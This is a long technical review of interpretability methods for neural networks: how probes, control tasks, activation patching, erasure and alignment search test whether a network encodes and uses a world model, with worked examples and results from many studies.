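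Finally, a world model is "causal" if its value determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the entire output. In the corridor, the cell determines the probabilities of all three moves, so a causally complete model is possible. To show that a model is causal, Li and colleagues recommend also testing activations that ordinary inputs don't produce. Otherwise, a value the network ignores could seem to determine the output because it always varies with something the network does use.

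Under this definition, good performance isn't evidence that a system represents something. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying it has a model of the game. This standard is stricter than the one in Richens and colleagues' theorem, under which the choices of a walker that looked up its moves in a table would contain a transition model.

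The definition leaves less room for error than Harding's conditions. If the activations give the wrong cell, the two routes disagree, and strictly speaking the network has no world model. Li and colleagues therefore accept approximate agreement and let the context determine how close it must be. They also allow for "local" world models, which agree with the world only in some situations, and suspect these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

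### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single neuron whose activation indicated whether a review was positive or negative, and it predicted sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. The network wrote negative continuations when the team fixed the neuron's value at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1.

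Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, φ is a person's judgement of the sentiment, and g reads the value of one neuron. The table applies each account to this evidence.

| Account | Does the neuron represent sentiment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Its value predicts the sentiment of a review. |
| Structural correspondence alone | Yes, but this means little | Higher values go with more positive reviews, but such matches are easy to find. |
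| Exploited structural correspondence (Shea, Williams) | Open | The network responds to two fixed values. This doesn't show that it responds systematically to differences in between, or that a closer match improves its predictions. |
| Harding | Partly shown | It carries information. Tests of use and misrepresentation would have to measure how well the network predicts, not the sentiment of what it writes. |
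| Yetman | Probably | It carries information and has a causal role in sentiment-related output. How robust this is would need further tests. |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes, at all three levels | The information is present, easy to read and affects the output. |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, as a causal but incomplete world model | It affects the sentiment of the output but doesn't determine the next character. |

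The main disagreement is over what the intervention shows. The intervention is enough to establish a Level 3 representation or a causal world model, because both only require the state to influence the output in the right way. Harding requires the information to help the network do its task, which is to predict characters. Turning up a neuron could make a network write more positively even if the network doesn't rely much on that neuron for ordinary predictions. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction in 2019, although Li and colleagues consider the results unclear.

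Shea's theory also allows a state to represent by exploiting a correlation, without any structure. If the neuron works like a switch with a positive and a negative setting, it is more like a vervet's alarm call than a map. Setting it to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would help show which it is. If the continuations became steadily more positive, that would be better evidence that the network exploits the order of the values.

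Whether the neuron is a "learned" world model depends on which functions we consider simple. No single character reveals a review's sentiment, so the neuron qualifies if we compare it only with single characters. It is much harder for the neuron to qualify if we also allow weighted word counts, because words such as "excellent" and "refund" reveal a good deal about sentiment. The neuron seems to count as emergent, since we can usually tell little about the sentiment of the whole review from a prediction of the next character.

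None of these results determines whether the neuron represents the reviewer's feelings or only the tone of the text. If a paid reviewer praises a product he hates, the neuron will presumably have a high value, which is an error only if it represents his feelings. We could test this by changing the value to match his real feelings. The network's predictions would probably get worse, because the rest of the review is likely to be full of praise too. Since training rewarded only good predictions, that result would suggest that the neuron represents tone. The experiment would need reviews in which feelings and tone differ, because they mostly match in honest reviews.

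### When a tool works because it matches the world

The idea of an exploited correspondence brings the mirror view and the tool view closer together. If a rat finds short routes because the links among its place cells match the distances among places, then its map is useful because it is accurate. The tool view explains why the map has to match the distances but not the colours of the walls. But any explanation of the rat's success also has to include the match itself, which is the kind of accuracy central to the mirror view.

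If a network predicts better because one of its internal structures matches the world, we can infer only that the match holds for the relations the network uses. Errors in other relations wouldn't have affected its predictions.

Some states may even be useful because they are inaccurate. Baker and colleagues mention an animal whose internal state means "a predator is nearby". Running from a harmless noise does the animal little harm, while failing to run from a predator may kill it, so it can do better with a state that produces many false alarms. On the mirror view, this state is a poor representation even though it helps the animal survive.

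But perhaps the state means "the risk is high enough to run". It would then be right in most of the cases we called false alarms, and the animal would do well because the state tracks whether the risk outweighs the downside of running. We could test this by training two artificial agents among the same predators, but penalizing one of them more for running. If that agent needed stronger evidence of a predator to enter the state, what the state represents would seem to include the penalty for running. If both agents entered the state at the same level of evidence and differed only in their responses, "a predator is nearby" would be the better description.

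## What can a probe show about what a network encodes?

Harding's first condition for representation is that a network's activations carry information about the property in question. Researchers usually test this with a probe. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, but high accuracy is hard to interpret.

### How to train a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) separates the original network, which stays fixed, from the probe, which has its own task and data. To probe the corridor network, we give it many walks and save one layer's activations, h, at the end of each walk. We label each h with the walker's true cell, fit the probe to most of these pairs, and test it on the rest.

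A linear probe has a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each cell k. It calculates a score s_k = w_k · h + b_k, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus the constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(s_k) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s_j)

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, where yₙ is the correct cell for walk n and N is the number of walks:

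L = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | hₙ)

A walk adds about 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives the correct cell a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if that probability is 0.2. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe can.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. After four moves, the walker is in cell 3 about 22 percent of the time, so a probe that always answers "not in cell 3" is right about 78 percent of the time without using the activations.

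### A network cannot add information to its input

The corridor network calculates its activations from the moves. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, to networks of this kind. If S is the input, R the activations and Z the property we are interested in, then

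I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; S)

No calculation on the moves can add information about the walker's cell. The weights store information from training, but they are the same for every walk, so they can't add information about which walk was taken.

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the language model BERT never produces exactly the same activations for two different inputs. If that holds, we could in principle recover a sentence from its activations, which means the activations carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe with enough data could then find almost anything that the input contained, so finding a property wouldn't show that the network had computed it.

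On this view, the best probe is the most accurate one, since it gives the best estimate of the information. But real probes fall well short of extracting all of it. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In theory BERT can't carry less information than fastText, yet their probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data and suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information.

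Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude that mutual information was never the right thing to measure. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but it is much less useful to a reader without the key. They measure usable information instead:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

Here V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(Z | R) is the lowest average loss a probe in V can achieve when given the activations, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without them. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input.

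A successful probe seems to show that the activations hold the property in a format that this family of probes can read. Format also matters to the network, because its later layers can extract information only in limited ways. But using a linear probe means guessing that the format is linear, so when the probe fails, the information may still be there in another format.

### A perfect score that means little

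Suppose we record walks of exactly four moves, train a probe on 1,000 of them, and find that it predicts the correct cell for every one of 1,000 new walks. The probe may still have memorised the answers, because there are only 35 different four-move walks from cell 1. Even the rarest have a probability of 1/54, so practically every walk in the test also occurs in the training data.

To find out, we can label each of the 35 walks with a random cell and train a second probe of the same kind on these labels. If this probe also scores 100 percent, the first result is evidence only that the activations differ from walk to walk, which is probably true even of an untrained network. Even a linear probe can fit random labels if the layer has 64 activations, as in Shai and colleagues' network, because weighted sums of 64 activations can usually match any labels on 35 points.

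A better test would keep every copy of seven of the walks out of the training data. A probe trained on random labels could then only guess the labels for those walks, and would be right about one time in five. If a probe trained on the real cells still identified the correct cells for the seven new walks, it would have found some regularity in how the activations vary with the cell.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for language probes. Their probes used the activations of the language model ELMo to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

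| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising words.

Pimentel and colleagues object that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Memorising words, they argue, is part of knowing a language. They also note that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a measure of how much a layer encodes, but they don't make a score of 97.3 percent stronger evidence about the layer when random tags yield 92.8 percent.

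Controls have to account for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers transplant it. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early an activation came. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat this control by an average of 0.28.

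### What was there before training?

A probe that hasn't memorised anything may still be reading something that the network didn't learn. One check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that depend only on the word, and randomised all the layers above them. Probes for parts of speech reached 91.3 percent on the word vectors alone, 95.7 percent on the first random layer and 97.8 percent on the first trained layer. About two thirds of the improvement over word vectors came without any training of the layers above. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can use. When the task was to name the type of a phrase, the corresponding figures were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4 percent, so most of that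 improvement came from training.

Voita and Titov also propose measuring how much work the probe has to do. Imagine that Alice has the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and she wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without any help. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to shorten the next message. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. The total is

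t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels in the next one. If the activations follow a simple rule, the probe finds it early and the total stays short. Memorised answers are no help with words that haven't come up yet.

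This measure can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). But sending the random tags took about 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

Another check is to probe the raw input, which identifies properties that were already easy to read there, like the cell number in the corridor. Researchers often subtract the score on the input from the score on a later layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would score worse than the plain word vectors, even though it contains the information they lack.

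Their alternative, conditional probing, gives one probe both the baseline B and the layer's activations h, and gives another probe B and a row of zeros:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, and the difference is what the layer adds to the baseline. In the language model RoBERTa, the usual subtraction suggests that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing shows that they mainly lose information the word vectors already contained, while context-dependent information lasts into much deeper layers.

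### When the decoder does the tracking

A probe can also contribute its own information about how the world works. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover the complete state of simple stories after every sentence. In one story, Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, so the football is now in the garden, although the last sentence doesn't mention it. Liu recorded the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence. A linear probe trained to predict the objects' locations was right only 42.0 percent of the time.

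Liu then built a decoder with more structure. A small network takes the activations for one sentence and scores each person's possible locations, each object's possible holders, and the possible changes since the previous sentence. The decoder searches for the best-scoring sequence through the whole story, then applies the fixed rule that an object is where its holder is, or where it last was if nobody holds it. This raised the accuracy to 98.1 percent, and the decoder got every location right in 82.8 percent of the stories.

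Liu accepts that these results don't show that the language model maintains or computes the story's state, including where the football is. When Liu gave the same decoder only the input word vectors of the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, it reached 98.5 percent. The sentence about Mary's walk gives her destination, and the decoder can use its own transition model to work out where the football is.

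We may learn more about the language model from the failure of the simpler probes. A probe that had to name the people's locations from only the activations at the end of one sentence was right just 50.9 percent of the time. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly finds that Llama 3.1 70B doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in a story at its final token. This is less surprising in a transformer, which doesn't have to carry forward a running summary.

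That study also warns that accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. If an object is in one of seven boxes, a probe that answers "not present" for every box is right about 86 percent of the time.

### A probe finds only what we ask about

Every probe so far depends on a label that the researcher chose. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it can't find a proposition that nobody anticipated. Ordinary probing also requires us to know the correct answers in advance, which is easy in a board game and much harder in most realistic cases.

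A probe can miss what a network encodes if it is trained on the wrong label. The last layer of the corridor network can merge the three middle cells, so a probe for all five cells might do badly, while a probe for "at the left wall, at the right wall or neither" would do well. In 2024, Li, Cao and Cheung proposed probing for several such abstractions of a situation, because a network may keep what it needs to reach a goal without keeping what it would need to predict the future. Such probes can therefore help decide between the mirror view and the tool view. The choice of label also mattered a great deal in the Othello experiments.

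A probe's success with one label doesn't rule out others, since a linear regression that recovers the cell number can recover the distance to the far wall equally well.

Some newer probes can put together propositions that were absent from their training data. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, trained separate probes for names, countries, foods and occupations. These might find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" in a text, but not who has which job. To connect names with facts, Feng and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in which the activations for a name resemble those for the facts about that person, and 50 dimensions out of 5,120 were enough. Their method pairs each occupation, food or country with the name whose activations are most similar in those dimensions.

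The probes were trained on simple sentences and tested on harder texts about two people, each with six facts to recover. The method recovered exactly the right facts in 97 percent of the simple texts, 55 percent of short stories and 26 percent of Spanish translations. Many of its mistakes were small. For the Spanish texts, correctly decoded facts made up on average 78 percent of all the facts that were either true or decoded.

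Feng and colleagues then added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the simple texts. When they questioned the model directly, its answers were all correct for only 7 percent of the texts, but the probes still recovered all the facts in 98 percent. The data-processing argument makes the probes' success less surprising, since the facts were still in the input, but it doesn't guarantee that probes trained without the instruction would still work. The network apparently recorded the facts in the same format whether or not it reported them correctly. The method covers only the kinds of fact that Feng and colleagues chose, each with at most 60 possible values.

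### Starting without labels

Other methods look for structure in the activations first and ask what it means afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is active. Training needs no labels. In a common version, it minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero.

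Chalmers describes the best-known application of dictionary learning, to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One was active mainly for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model constantly write about the bridge. The dictionary seemed to have separate features for just over half of London's 32 boroughs.

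Deciding what a feature means still requires labels. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but Claude itself did the interpreting. The feature for one particular bridge also responded to other bridges. A more serious limit for world models is that most features seem to represent concepts, not states of affairs. The features for "Australia" and "hot" could both be active without showing whether the text says that Australia is hot.

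Researchers turned to such dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were when the network used later improvements in architecture and kept the same size and training data.

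Language models give some support to this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the network's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

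Whole networks may not be as easy to read in this way. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has one main function, researchers still have to work out what thousands of them do together.

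Belief states may be difficult for both methods. A sparse dictionary might split Shai and colleagues' triangle of beliefs into many features, and someone inspecting neurons one at a time might miss it. They found it with regression because they had already calculated which beliefs to look for.

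## How can one test whether a network uses what it encodes?

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. To test whether the network does, researchers change the activations and observe the output. They can erase the property, copy in activations from another input, or edit an activation to a chosen value. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, because with erasure researchers predict only that the output will get worse, while with an edit they predict what the new output should be.

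### Erasing, patching and editing

Suppose a linear probe reads the walker's cell off the corridor network's activations. The probe's weights pick out a few directions in which the activations vary with the cell. To erase the cell, we replace each activation h with

h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the probe's directions. Afterwards, all activations are the same in those directions, so this probe can no longer tell the cells apart. A new probe may still decode the cell from other directions, so researchers usually train one and repeat the procedure.

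If the network uses the cell, erasing the directions that encode it should make its predictions worse. For example, the network might predict steps to the right from cell 5. Almost any damage makes predictions worse, so erasing these directions has to do more harm than erasing random directions to the same extent. Even then, the erased directions may have carried something else, such as the length of the walk. If predictions don't get worse, the network may still use the cell, because it may contain a second copy or later layers may repair the damage.

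Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We save the activations of one component during this run and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for retrieving a landmark's location.

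But it might carry the名 name of the landmark rather than the city, and later layers might use that name to look up the city. To narrow this down, the two inputs should differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested. In the corridor, "right, stay, stay, right" ends in cell 3, and four steps right end in cell 5. Both walks have four moves and end with a step right. If copying activations from the second walk into the first lowers the probability of another step right from 1/3 to 0, neither the length of the walk nor its last move can explain the change.

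Editing doesn't require a second input. If a probe reports the number w · h + b, the smallest change that makes it report k instead is to add

(k − w · h − b) w ÷ |w|²

to h. This lets us change the reading from 3 to 5, or to values that no ordinary input produces, as researchers did when they edited the boards in Othello networks. If the predictions change as expected for every value, that is strong evidence of use. But the probe's direction is the one that best predicts the label, and the network may rely on a different direction that partly overlaps with it. A large enough edit could then work for the wrong reason, and a small one could fail although the network uses the property.

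### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching becomes a more demanding test if we first write down the algorithm that we think the network follows. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and we think it does so in two steps: S = a + b, then Y = S + c. An interchange intervention runs this algorithm on a base input x but gives S the value it would have for a source input x′. We can write the result as

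A(x, S ← S(x′))

Let the base be 2 + 3 + 4 and the source 6 + 5 + 3. The source gives S = 11, so the algorithm returns 11 + 4 = 15, although the correct sums are 9 and 14. To do the same in the network, we choose the activations h that we think hold S, save them while the network adds the source numbers, and insert them while it adds the base numbers:

N(x, h ← h(x′))

The output depends on what those activations carry.

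| What the copied activations carry | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |
| The first number | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 11 + 4 | 15 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 8 | 10 |
| The final total | 14 | 14 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

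The idea behind the test is causal abstraction, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define by means of a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under τ if two conditions hold:

- every state of the algorithm corresponds to at least one state of the network; and
- the permitted interventions on the algorithm are exactly the ones that τ produces from interventions on the network, so that intervening on either has the same effect.

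The abstraction is "strong" if the algorithm permits every possible intervention, and "constructive" if τ also calculates each variable from its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. High interchange accuracy is evidence for an abstraction, but only for the variables and inputs the researcher tested.

The network would also output 15 if the copied activations carried the first two numbers separately, because it would then calculate 6 + 5 + 4. The more we copy, the less we learn from a success about what the network has computed, so researchers look for the smallest part that works.

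### Searching for the right directions

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for the directions that carry it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the procedure. It multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix W, reserves some of the resulting coordinates for the variable, copies those coordinates from the source and transforms everything back:

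ĥ = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h + D W h′ ]

Here h comes from the base, h′ from the source, and I is the identity matrix. D is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each reserved coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Training leaves the network's own weights alone and adjusts W to minimise

−(1/N) Σₙ log p(cₙ | xₙ, ĥₙ)

where cₙ is the algorithm's output after the interchange, such as 15 in the example. Researchers then measure the interchange accuracy on new pairs.

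We can try this on a network that stores the first two numbers in separate activations, (2, 3) for the base and (6, 5) for the source. The search might choose the sum and difference of the two numbers as its new coordinates, and pick the sum as the one to swap. Replacing the base's sum, 5, with the source's, 11, while keeping the base's difference gives (5, 6). The base's third number is 4, so the network returns 5 + 6 + 4 = 15. The test succeeds although no single activation holds the sum. If the network stores the third number in the same way and adds all three at the end, the test will also succeed for an algorithm that starts by adding the last two numbers. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many algorithms can fit one network, so a match doesn't establish that the network follows the steps in the order we wrote down.

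### Edits that push activations where they never go

All these tests assume that the network could plausibly have produced the changed activations. Grant and colleagues show that this assumption easily fails. For example, if the activations for one category fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. They proved that the same happens for almost every shape if one tries enough combinations. They also tested three common methods, including alignment search, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

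Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, as when the shift adds a vector v that the next weight matrix turns into zero. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. The network may then give the expected output through a mechanism it never normally uses, or change in a way the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If we claim only that a layer's output depends on the cell, it doesn't matter how the layer's individual neurons contribute, but it does if the claim is about those neurons.

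Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy. It makes harmful cases less likely but doesn't identify them. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), identifying them is hard because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases on which to test a detector.

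### A dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which an intervention succeeds through an idle pathway. It turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals the input. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third does the work.

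Suppose we copy activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Copying h₁ alone or h₂ alone changes nothing. But if we copy along the direction that combines them equally, as alignment search might do, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h₃. The variation in h₁ has activated h₂, which plays no part in the network's ordinary calculation.

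They found what looks like the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that some components signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to pick the name that isn't repeated. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying the signal in two places. One was a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, which the earlier research had found to contribute little. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100 percent no preference is left on average, and above that the average preference is for the wrong name.

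| What they copied | Preference removed (%) | Answers that switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

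Removing a component that shouldn't matter eliminates most of the effect in the block, while the effect in the residual stream mostly survives. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the block have no influence on its output, so a search can pick up a lot of variation that doesn't affect the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They apply the same check to h₃ in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Part of h₃ also lies in directions that the output weights ignore. When they remove that part, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the right direction fails the check.

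That figure depends on how Wu and colleagues remove part of the direction, which shortens it. If we restore it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues describe doing in their check, the output is 5 again. But the check still fails in the tiny network, because the misleading direction then also gives 5. Without restoring the length, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the good one. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, since rotating the three activations would swap their roles. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

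Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model solves 91.6 percent of these tasks, and they consider a patch that switches 4.2 percent of its answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Both points seem fair, but neither explains how patching a direction in the block can remove 46.7 percent of the preference when patching the entire block removes none.

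### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer an explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?* They proved that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, copying the whole activation from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The misleading direction contributes 4, h₃ contributes another 4, and the direction in which h₁ and h₂ change oppositely contributes −4. If we copied only the first two, the output would be 9, which is higher than the 5 that the source input produces.

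Ordinary alignment search rewards a larger effect no matter how large it already is, so it tends to find parts like these. On one benchmark, the directions it found typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared. A similar change removed most of the excess inside the network too.

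Their remedy is to report the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. By this test, the block in GPT-2 carries little or none of the name signal on its own. The residual stream clearly carries it, but the learned direction still overstates the effect somewhat, giving 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent for the whole activation.

### With no limits on the map, any algorithm fits

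Alignment search normally uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible one. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction to linear maps, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the whole input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as an unlimited probe can compute a property that the network never computed.

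The experiments support this. On a task of judging which items are equal, nonlinear maps reached more than 80 percent interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100 percent on randomly initialised language models. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve the task.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the problem but, as with linear probes, can miss information stored in another format. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A researcher can still choose the class of maps before seeing the results and run the same search on an untrained network. If that search also succeeds, the match is weak evidence of what training produced. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed.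 The complexity of the simplest map that fits may therefore be more informative than whether any map fits.

### A map in the activations that goes unused

The gap between encoding and use is clearest when a language model has to learn a structure from its prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They placed unrelated words on the squares of a hidden 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, or along a line of 16 or 25 places. The prompt listed words from neighbouring places, and for the grids the list followed a random walk. As the list grew longer, the models' activations for the words came to reflect the hidden layout, with neighbouring words closer together.

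In one experiment, the models had to name a word that could come next. They did this reliably when they continued the list directly, but struggled when the list was in the user's message and the answer had to come in the model's reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

A second experiment required the models to use the layout in a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave six or ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and then asked about another word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models' best accuracy was around 40 percent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 percent, so difficulty with the rule can't explain all of the failures. The words' activations also showed the layout less clearly in the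 examples than in the walk.

Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models among them solved the grid tasks almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned layouts are largely inert, meaning that a probe could read them but they play no causal role in the new task. However, the researchers didn't intervene on any activations, so the models' poor answers could have come from ignoring the layout or from using it badly.

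### Worked examples that may put the map to use

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added the missing intervention in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed fruit names on five kinds of grid and gave the models a walk of 48 to 80 steps, followed by a few examples of a rule, moving two squares to the right. Some prompts began with up to 32 complete worked examples, each with its own arrangement of fruits, walk, rule examples and answer. The main tests used three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

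Worked examples raised accuracy for every model and grid. A linear probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples, so they don't seem to have improved the map. They moved it to different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them.

To test for use, Matsutani and colleagues erased the map from the activations in up to 20 rounds, training new probes as they went. As a control, they removed equally large components in random directions. They measured how far each erasure lowered the log probability of the right answer on 300 prompts. For the smallest model on the 4-by-4 grid, the results were:

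| Worked examples | Drop after erasing the map | Drop after random erasure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 | −0.104 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

The difference rose by 0.158. The increase appeared in all 15 combinations of model and grid and was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that worked examples lead models to use the map more, though still only partially.

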